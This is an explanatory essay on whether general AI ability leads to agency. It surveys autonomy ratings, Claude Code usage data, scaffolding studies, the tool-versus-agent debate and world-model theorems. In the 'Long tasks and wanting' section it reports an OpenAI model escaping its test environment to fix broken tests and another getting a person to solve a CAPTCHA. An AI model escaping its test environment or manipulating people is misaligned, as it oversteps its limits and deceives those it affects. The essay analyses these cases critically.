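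One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents that locate a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair. Zheng and colleagues rate the system's capability at C4, so it could run at A4. The company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could also run it at A2, where it only makes recommendations, without changing its capability rating.

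Another system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It is rated C3 but allowed only A2, partly because choosing the wrong size of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

In the drilling-data case, permission therefore varies while capability is held constant. The same case also includes a change in capability. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialised agent only C3 but the whole system C4, because the supervising agent can chain the others together to pursue one goal. The ratings are employees' judgements of two of their own company's systems, so they illustrate the scheme more than they test it.

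### Thirty products, three families of models

Commercial products also vary in how much autonomy they are given. Staufer and colleagues rated the 30 agents in their index using Feng, McDonald and Zhang's autonomy levels. (Feng is an author of both papers.) Nearly all of these products run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions are from Chinese developers that have their own models.

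| Kind of product | Number in the index | Typical level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise agents, while staff design them | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same enterprise agents, once deployed | 13 | 3 to 5 |

The chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 take a set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Users often can't steer a browser agent, which clicks and types on web pages, until it finishes. An employee usually chooses an enterprise agent's triggers, actions and limits by hand, but afterwards an incoming email alone may start it with nobody watching.

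These ranges are typical rather than strict. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent, which counts as a chat assistant, at levels 2 to 4. It stops for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, whereas Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, proceeds without asking once the user has started it.

A single product can cover most of the autonomy scale. Ordinary chat is at level 1, while the same product's "deep research" setting, which searches for sources and writes a long report, is at levels 3 to 5. Breeze, the software company HubSpot's system for building business agents, supports only OpenAI's models. Its agents reach level 5 when a change in a database triggers them, so models from one company can power both the least and the most autonomous products.

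The index compares families of models, which contain models of different sizes and ages. A product may also switch models for longer jobs. So the index doesn't hold generality exactly constant, but differences in generality are unlikely to explain a pattern that follows the kind of product so closely.

A more serious limitation is that the ratings are based only on public information, with no experimental testing, according to *Further Details*, a page on the AI Agent Index's website. The annotators found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The ratings describe products as of 31 December 2025 and don't show how often an agent succeeds at the level its developer allows. Because the index leaves out agents that serve a single field, we also can't use it to compare how much freedom narrow and general agents get.

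Staufer and colleagues call browser agents and deployed enterprise agents "the most agentic" based on these levels, but that doesn't follow under OpenAI's definition. An enterprise agent that sends a reminder before each meeting may run at level 5, but its goal is easy and its environment is simple.

### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Product documents describe the autonomy users can grant, and usage data show how much of it they grant in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used data from Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by systems that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Researchers could follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish but could examine the tool calls only individually.

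In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and this changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic released new models during this period, which could have caused the rise. But the company argues that if better models were the cause, the figure would have jumped at each release, whereas it rose smoothly. It suggests that users were also learning to trust the product and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because users don't all switch to a new model on the same day and the figures are seven-day averages, both of which could have smoothed out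 some of the jumps.

More experienced users of the product gave Claude more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

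It is less clear that experience causes the change. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

Claude sometimes exercised less autonomy than its users had granted. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic says the autonomy a system exercises depends jointly on the model, the user and the product's design.

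Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It mentions an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But Anthropic says these numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures human working time, and a model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. METR also tests models with no human interaction and no real consequences, and a user with a live website might reasonably want a success rate above 50%.

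The company's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff could therefore intervene less without getting worse results, but these figures don't measure how much autonomy went unused, because a more capable system would also need fewer interventions. An overhang seems likely because some users grant much more freedom than others, but its size is unknown.

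All of these data come from one company's customers, and the Claude Code data are overwhelmingly about programming, where people can test the results fairly easily. Claude also did much of the classifying. The length of a turn is an imperfect measure, since a faster model would do the same work in less time. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

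Anthropic's later data use different measures. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took an average of about 10 actions per user message.

The number of actions also depended on how well the user knew the subject. Messages from novices led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for experts. A difference remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. So even with similar models, people who can give better instructions get longer stretches of independent work. The study excluded sessions that ran without a user present, where autonomy is presumably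 highest.

By August, Anthropic had also made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode an automated check reviews each action in place of the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made the change because, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, and users approved 97% of the requests they did see.

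Anthropic published these figures to justify the new default, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, many users had been supervising Claude less closely than their settings implied. The 20% and 40% figures from February describe the product before the default changed. Anthropic increased the autonomy many people grant Claude by changing a setting, without needing a new model.

### What changes besides permission

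OpenAI defines agenticness by what a system can achieve with little supervision, and users who stop approving each command haven't made Claude any better at programming. The five levels, the index's ratings and most of Anthropic's data therefore don't measure agenticness in this sense. They show that the autonomy granted to similar models varies widely between uses, and it can vary in this way while the systems' capacity stays the same.

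Evidence about capacity has to come from tests in which nobody helps the system and only the scaffold changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on one public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% in a more general one, while a version of GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds and five models by Starace, in which the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 percentage points.

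*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a model that received the same request to make a computer game in two setups. As a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. In a fuller scaffold with several agents, it took six hours and $200 and produced a working one. Much of the improvement may have come from the additional time and money, but a scaffold that can keep a model working productively for six hours still makes the system more agentic.

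In other tests, the scaffold had a much smaller effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with the model fixed, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points with the scaffold fixed. In the paper's own experiments, no scaffold was consistently best, and a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another. The paper also warns that many published comparisons rely on single runs, so some reported differences may be due to chance.

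The scaffold's effect may be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results on software repair in which GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. The much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that range could reflect the difference between the two models.

However, these experiments compare working scaffolds with each other, not an agent with a chatbot. If a task requires changing files and running programs, a model with no scaffold can't complete it, however much it knows about programming. Moving from chatbot to agent therefore raises capacity a great deal, even if the choice between good scaffolds sometimes matters little.

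An agent can perform better with a smaller scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes a case in which engineers cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Counting a product's tools is therefore a poor way to estimate how agentic it is.

Adding a scaffold doesn't change the model's generality, but it may change the generality of the whole system. For example, a chatbot that gains a web browser can book hotels and fill in forms as well as answer questions. A chatbot and a general-purpose agent therefore differ in both agenticness and generality. The software-repair tests separate the two properties better because they cover only one kind of work. A higher score on them means that the system is better at finishing jobs alone, not that it can do a wider range of them.

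Training can also move abilities from the scaffold into the model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, researchers trained a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of another model together with its scaffold on small tasks, such as matching nested brackets and solving Sokoban puzzles. Sufficiently large students matched the original pair and eventually did better. Some developers already train their models for use with particular scaffolds. A model that has learned to plan and check its work in this way relies less on the software around it, so training can make one system more agentic than another even when their models have equally broad knowledge.

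## Arguments that general ability leads to agency

Equally general systems can differ in agenticness, but general ability could still push systems towards agency, making it hard to keep a very general system from becoming an agent. People have argued about this since at least 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool that never acts for itself.

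### Tool AI and the pressure to automate

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then takes that action, whereas the tool displays its answer and leaves the decision to a person. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes, shows the best one, and lets a driver who dislikes it ask for another. Karnofsky held that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose to build a tool, and he expected AGI to work this way by default. If he is right, a system could become extremely general without becoming an agent.

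Gwern Branwen quotes this proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and rejects it, partly through an economic argument with four premises.

1. People want results more than advice. They would rather be at their destination than have good directions for getting there.
2. A person who must approve or carry out each step limits the speed of the whole process.
3. As the machine improves, the person contributes less, and may eventually add more errors than they remove.
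4. People who use agents will therefore outcompete people who use tools, so someone will always have a reason to switch.

The point about speed follows from Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a program drafts a contract in 30 minutes and a lawyer reviews it in another 30. If the program becomes ten times faster, the job takes 33 minutes. Even if drafting took no time, the job would still take 30 minutes, so a faster program can at most double output as long as the lawyer reviews each contract.

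Gwern supports the claim about errors with the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Anthropic reports that users approved the great majority of Claude Code's requests, which suggests that human review may already add little in some programming work. However, the few requests they refused could include the ones that mattered most.

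These premises explain why people grant systems more autonomy, and why developers would train systems that can be trusted with it. But they only partly depend on generality. Gwern's two main examples, a chess program and a trading algorithm, are both very narrow, and each makes the human dispensable by performing well at one task. Generality matters because a broader system can replace people in more kinds of work, including the small tasks between the main steps that a company would otherwise keep someone on to do.

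The weakest premise is that competition always favours the agent. Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the switch to agents, but insists that the pressure will remain. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (technical report, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2019) that the pressure itself is weak for some decisions. On a battlefield or in a market, the need for quick reactions can justify handing tactical control to a machine. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, so people have time to evaluate the machine's advice. A company might let software place thousands of trades a day and still decide for itself whether to buy a competitor.

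### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern gives more weight to another argument, that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions. Learning and computing involve a great many choices, and a system that makes those choices well learns more from the same resources. It can choose:

- which parts of an input to examine closely, and how long to work on a hard case;
- which examples to learn from, and how much to change after each one;
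- which new data to request;
- how to design the network that does the learning;
- which experiments to run in the outside world.

Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a component fails. If it can choose its tests, it can start at 500 degrees and rule out half the range. Ten tests, each halving the remaining range, narrow the answer to within one degree. A system that has to learn from tests at random temperatures would need around 1,000 results to do as well. Gwern cites the general result that choosing examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

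AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which is a task for a tool, and reached the level of a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in those records.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so it will match the tool where acting doesn't help and can do better where it does. Gwern adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future for exploring to be worthwhile.

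But this proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. It doesn't show that a tool can't be general or that it would be much worse. Gwern allows that someone could accept the proof and still believe the two are equally intelligent. He also admits that letting a system make its own choices is harder to engineer and can take much more computing power to train, so a developer with a fixed budget might do better with a tool.

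The argument also uses "agent" very broadly. Gwern's list includes attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A translation program that uses attention selects parts of its input to focus on, but this does little to make it agentic under OpenAI's definition. The same is true of a network that spends longer on blurry photographs. Of the choices on the list, only experiments in the outside world clearly require agenticness, and a tool could propose those for people to carry out.

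*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on a discussion forum, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the advice a tool might give. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources they control. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. The post calls this a "somewhat weaker argument", and the person can reject the plan. But it shows how a system that never acts could give people good reasons to make it an agent.

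### Broad ability from many services

Drexler's main objection is to the assumption, which both sides of the tool debate tend to share, that very broad ability would belong to one system. He proposes that it could come from a large collection of AI services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler uses language translation to show how much knowledge a service can have. A translation system would benefit from knowing history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of them. But its task ends when it has turned one text into another. Training it for both quality and efficiency pushes it to use its computing power only for the translation. Even if it knew far more than any human, it would have no reason to make plans about the world.

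A translation service can't design a bridge, even if it knows a lot about bridges, so a single service isn't general in the sense of performing many tasks. The generality comes from the whole collection, which includes a service that develops new services when someone needs a task that no existing one covers. Drexler remarks in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 talk, that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

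Drexler's distinction between developing a system and using it also answers part of the argument from learning. Developers can use experience from millions of miles of driving to improve every car, without any car deciding what to learn. Similarly, a laboratory could use highly active methods to choose data and designs, then release a product that makes no such choices.

Drexler denies that general ability requires an agent that has open-ended goals and rebuilds itself, but he doesn't deny that people will want agents. His collection of services includes "task-oriented agents", and some of the services co-ordinate others. OpenAI's definition of agenticness doesn't require open-ended goals, so a collection that could take on a large engineering project, divide up the work and deliver the result with little supervision would be highly agentic as a whole, even if no single service were. Zheng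 and colleagues' drilling-data system is a small example, since they rated it above each of the specialised agents inside it.

Since 2019, commercial agents have mostly done bounded jobs, as he expected, and stopped when they finished. But he also expected developers to build broad ability by combining narrower systems, whereas nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index depend on one of a few very general models. The services model therefore remains a good argument that broad ability needn't come with lasting, open-ended goals. It is a weaker argument against a link between generality and agenticness, because the same general models that answer questions now power the agents.

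### Long tasks and wanting

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) is about a different kind of ability, carrying out long projects such as novel large-scale engineering. Language models at the time were poor at such projects and showed few signs of wanting anything. Soares, an AI safety researcher, claims that these are more or less the same fact.

1. A long task in a large and partly hidden world will meet obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
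2. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must find ways around the obstacles and then return to the same target. If each surprise sent it off towards something else, it would rarely arrive.
3. A system that brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles "wants" that outcome in a behavioural sense.
4. So a system that succeeds at long tasks will want things in that sense.

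Soares uses "wants" to describe behavior, not feelings, and borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say it had a goal, whatever was going on inside it. Wanting also comes in degrees. A chess program that can win however its opponent plays already wants checkmate to some extent.

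Defined like this, wanting is very close to agenticness. The blender handles surprises, works without help and reaches its goal in a kitchen rather than on a worktop, so it scores higher on several of OpenAI's components of agenticness. Soares calls the connection almost tautological. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect agenticness in systems that finish long tasks alone, but it does not link long tasks to general ability. Chess takes many moves but very little breadth, and a medical reference system might answer questions from every speciality without ever doing anything that takes more than a minute.

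Soares partly fills the gap by saying that the way to succeed at long tasks is probably to become a "robust generalist". An engineering project may run into a steel shortage, a supplier dispute and a calculation error, and a system that can deal with only one of these will fail. But even if long tasks require general ability, it doesn't follow that a system with that ability will take them on or do them well.

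One way to resist the argument is to have an AI system give advice while people carry out the work. They could ask the system what to do next, do it, report what happened and ask again. The project might last a year, though the system would only ever answer questions. It couldn't avoid this back-and-forth by writing a complete plan at the start, because a research project with 20 rounds of experiments and three possible results per round has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of results. The system therefore has to respond to events as they happen, and it and the people following its advice together steer towards the project's goal. The AI system itself still has little independent execution when people carry out the steps, but if software carries them out, the whole system is an agent.

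Another reply accepts that the system wants something but points out that what it wants comes from the user. A language model asked to get a program working will look for ways around each error, but if the user asks for a poem instead, it drops the program. Such a system can be very persistent within a task without having any goal that outlasts it. Soares disagrees about what training will produce. He thinks a system is unlikely to learn exactly the goals its developers intended, just as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and they went on to invent birth control.

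That disagreement is important for AI risk, because people can redirect a system whose goals come from its instructions. It matters less here, because OpenAI's definition doesn't depend on where goals come from or how long they last. A system that spends a day pursuing goals it was given and then stops can be highly agentic. The reply refutes the link between agency and a system having its own goals, but not the link between long tasks and agenticness.

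A reader's critical review, posted under Soares's essay, lists three ways capable systems might still be safe. A system could want to act with integrity, and that could win when it conflicts with the system's other goals. Its wants could take a form that doesn't lead it to turn on people in new situations. Or people could decline to build systems that complete long tasks alone, for example by keeping humans in the loop. Only the last would prevent agency, and it depends on people's restraint.

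*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, restates the argument with examples. OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. In both cases the system found its own way around an obstacle, as the argument predicts. Neither case shows that the system had a goal beyond the task, and two anecdotes can't show how often such behaviour occurs or whether it increases with general ability.

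### A theorem about general agents

Engineers have long disagreed about whether a flexible agent needs an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent does need an internal model if it can reach a wide enough range of goals over several steps. The proof applies to systems that are already agents, so it doesn't show that general ability leads to agency.

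The proof treats the world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and each action has some probability of leading to each of the other states. Richens and colleagues make the following assumptions.

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The probabilities never change.
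- The agent doesn't act at random. In the same situation, with the same goal, it always does the same thing.
- Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth of the goal.

They give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A good robot chooses whichever is more likely to succeed.

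A "world model" is an estimate of the probabilities with a limited error. The theorem states that for an agent that is competent at all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, anyone who can observe its choices can work out an estimate that satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

- P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.
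- P̂ is the estimate worked out from the agent's choices.
- δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 reaches it at least 60% of the time.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Even for a poor agent with δ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.07 when n is 1,001. So an agent can't reach very deep goals, even unreliably, unless its behaviour reflects accurate knowledge of how the world works.

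A toy case shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the door shuts again after each attempt. An experimenter who doesn't know the 70% figure gives a robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can step left or right before pressing the button ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't influence the door, so its only real decision is which way to step.

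When r is 6, stepping right succeeds 65% of the time, so an ideal robot steps right. When r is 7, stepping left succeeds 62% of the time, so it steps left. From this switch, the experimenter can conclude that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the same method narrows the range to about one percentage point. The theorem holds for any robot design because the experimenter never looks inside the robot.

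Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke their assumptions, in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's strict assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully see their surroundings, as long as δ is below one half. (At one half, an agent could choose a side by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.) Cifuentes also proves that for agents that don't act at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent needn't be as general as the original theorem assumed.

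The extension to partly hidden worlds is less impressive than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that in his proof the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first step. It only has to understand the arithmetic of which side is likelier to win, and it might even reach a goal without knowing it. He adds that the result could fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

### Which way the theorem runs

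The theorem shows that an agent that can reach many goals must have a model of the world. A claim that general knowledge leads to agency would need the converse, that having a model of the world makes a system an agent. A weather model can predict storms accurately without trying to cause them, and nothing in the proof suggests that it would start trying if it became more accurate or covered more of the planet.

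"General" also has a special meaning here: the agents in the experiment could reach many goals in a world of 20 states, not work in law, medicine and carpentry. The world model is information that someone could extract from the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to many different things, from video generators to learned simulators, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover everything with that name.

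Richens and colleagues also prove that agents which care only about the next step don't need a world model. To pick the best immediate action, an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. So the need for a model comes from goals with several steps, which fits Soares's emphasis on long tasks.

One premise in the paper supports an argument in the other direction. A planner with an accurate world model and a goal can work out what to do, and Richens and colleagues say that such a model could in principle support any well-defined objective without further experience. This makes agency easier to add to a general predictor, which lacks only a goal, a planning method and a means of acting, but someone or something still has to supply them.

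### Predicting people who act

Language models have a more direct connection to agency than weather models do, because they learn from text that people wrote for a purpose. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model has to infer something about the writer's beliefs and goals to predict such text well. If a letter begins with a polite complaint about a broken kettle, the writer probably wants a refund, and a model that infers this will predict the next paragraph better than one that has only learned which words tend to follow "kettle".

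The argument applies to plans as well as moods. A model that predicts the next move in records of chess games has to find strong moves to predict a grandmaster accurately, so it needs much of a strong player's ability. But when the record is of a beginner's game, an accurate model predicts blunders, because it isn't aiming to win even though it is able to play well.

*Simulators*, a 2022 forum post by a writer who uses the name Janus, centers on the distinction between a language model and the characters in its text. It compares the model to a simulator and the characters to the things being simulated. A character may lie, scheme or try to save the world, and the model will continue the text whatever the character does, just as the laws of physics apply equally to a thief and a police officer. On this view, asking what the model itself wants confuses it with its characters.

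A system that can predict all sorts of human writing must be able to predict how people plan, argue and recover from mistakes. This is the strongest reason to expect general ability to bring some capacity for agency. Gwern had thought the danger of agents arising inside tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only to predict text, proved able to imitate agents. But the effect depends on what kinds of things a system learns to predict. AlphaFold could learn to predict the structure of every molecule in nature without learning anything about planning, because its data would contain no examples of it.

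The distinction between a model and its characters is also less reassuring once the text has consequences. If a model predicts the commands a competent assistant would write, and a scaffold executes them, those commands can change real files. Developers also train models further by rewarding them for finishing tasks, so a modern assistant isn't a pure predictor of human text. *Simulators* describes a model just after its first stage of training better than it describes the products people use.

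### Scientist AI

If predictors aren't agents, perhaps developers could build a very general predictor and keep it from becoming an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to please or imitate people. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty, so that the system would not state one theory confidently when several fit the evidence.

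Richens and colleagues class this proposal with "passive oracles", which are essentially world models. Their theorem allows for such a system because it requires agents to have world models but doesn't require world models to have agents. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using the system to help human scientists and as a guardrail for other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

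The usual objection is that anyone could turn a good question-answerer into an agent by adding a simple scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards some goal. The scaffold would need no intelligence, because the answers would supply every difficult judgement. This setup is the same as the adviser in the discussion of long tasks, but without the person.

The objection is correct that the combined system would be an agent by any definition based on what it achieves. But it also implies that the question-answerer wasn't very agentic before someone added the loop. Whoever controls the question-answerer might be able to stop people from adding one, by limiting who can use it or by refusing automated requests. The design therefore supports the view that generality and agency are conceptually independent, although in practice people would have to work to keep general systems from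 being turned into agents.

It is harder to tell whether a Scientist AI could match the agents companies are building. If Gwern is right that acting improves learning, a Scientist AI might fall behind, although people could run the experiments it recommends. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no system to compare with the commercial agents of 2026. Meanwhile, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, commercial developers are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

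### Tendency and necessity

None of these arguments shows that a general system must be an agent. A language model that only answers questions is already a partial counterexample, because it has broad knowledge but does very little independent execution. Such a model can't manage a building site or run a company, so it isn't fully general if "general" means being able to do most of what people do, as it does in Morris and colleagues' description of AGI. Many human jobs consist of long projects with little supervision, and a system that could do all those jobs on its own would have to be highly agentic. But that would follow from including agentic work in the definition of generality, and it wouldn't show whether breadth produces agency.

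The case that generality tends to cause agency is much stronger. A more general model is useful for more kinds of work, so people have more reasons to let it act. A model that has learned to predict people also already has much of the planning ability that an agent needs. Together these make it profitable and cheap to turn general models into agents. The first cause depends on human decisions, so laws or company policies could weaken it. Soares's argument would add a cause that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to add a loop, but only if systems also become able to finish longer tasks as they become more general, which is an empirical question his argument doesn't settle.

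## Do more general models score higher as agents?

If general ability leads to agency, language models that do better on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning should also tend to do better at finishing long jobs alone. Researchers test both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. Agentic benchmarks require many actions in a row, such as clicking through a website or repairing a program, while other benchmarks ask questions that a model can answer in one reply.

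These tests measure generality only roughly. Researchers usually report a model's "general capability", meaning how well it does across a broad set of benchmarks. This score can rise when a model gets better at tasks it could already attempt, so it reflects performance as well as generality.

### GPT-4 in 2023

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, its knowledge was much more impressive than its ability to act. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck and colleagues reported that it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. A few months later, *WebArena* tested it on 812 tasks in working copies of common kinds of website, including an online shop, a forum and a code-sharing site. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, and humans completed 78.24%.

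The questions in *GAIA* (2023) have short answers that take several steps to find. For example, one answer is the city where certain Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper ended up. According to a table in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), people averaged 91% on GAIA and GPT-4 averaged 4%. With plugins that a person chose for each question, GPT-4 reached 14.6% but solved none of the hardest questions.

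Scores on both benchmarks have risen a great deal since then, partly because of better scaffolds. *WebOperator* (2025) lists WebArena scores of 15.0% for GPT-4 in one scaffold, 35.5% for GPT-4 in another, and 53.0% for a system that uses the later GPT-4o. *WebATLAS* (2025) reports that many of the original tasks can't be completed at all, so nobody should expect a score of 100%. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), though on a different set of questions from the earlier table's. All these models are more than a year older than the leading models of October 2026.

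GPT-4 shows that a language model can know about many subjects and still be a poor agent. But one example isn't enough to tell whether models with broader knowledge tend to be better agents.

### One main dimension in the scores

In late 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI used principal component analysis to compare the results of many models on many benchmarks, in a post titled *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

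Suppose a class of students all sit the same ten exams. If students who do well in physics also tend to do well in history and French, a single number for each student can summarise most of the differences in their marks. Principal component analysis finds that number by weighting each exam so that the weighted total captures as much of the variation between students as possible. This total is the first component. The second component is the weighted total that captures the most of the remaining variation.

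Epoch analysed models' scores on benchmarks from 2023 onwards, including only models with at least eight scores. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance in scores. All its weights were positive, and the largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30. GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, had 0.23. So models that did better on science questions also tended to do better at a task that takes many actions.

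The second component partly separates agentic tasks from others. Its largest positive weights were on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), all of which require a model to act. Its largest negative weights were on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Claude models scored highest on this component and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

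This second component was only borderline significant, meaning random data could have produced one almost as large. Epoch also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the scores look more consistent than they are. The analysis therefore gives good evidence that agentic and other abilities rise together, and weak evidence that agentic ability also varies separately.

Other analyses disagree about how many dimensions the scores have. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one analysis that found three factors among 29 models and another in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. But those benchmarks consist of short exercises in knowledge, mathematics,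 science and programming, so they don't show whether agentic ability belongs to the same dimension.

Krakauer also found signs that the general factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from the year after GPT-4's release, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length. Krakauer warns that these conclusions are provisional because the samples are so small.

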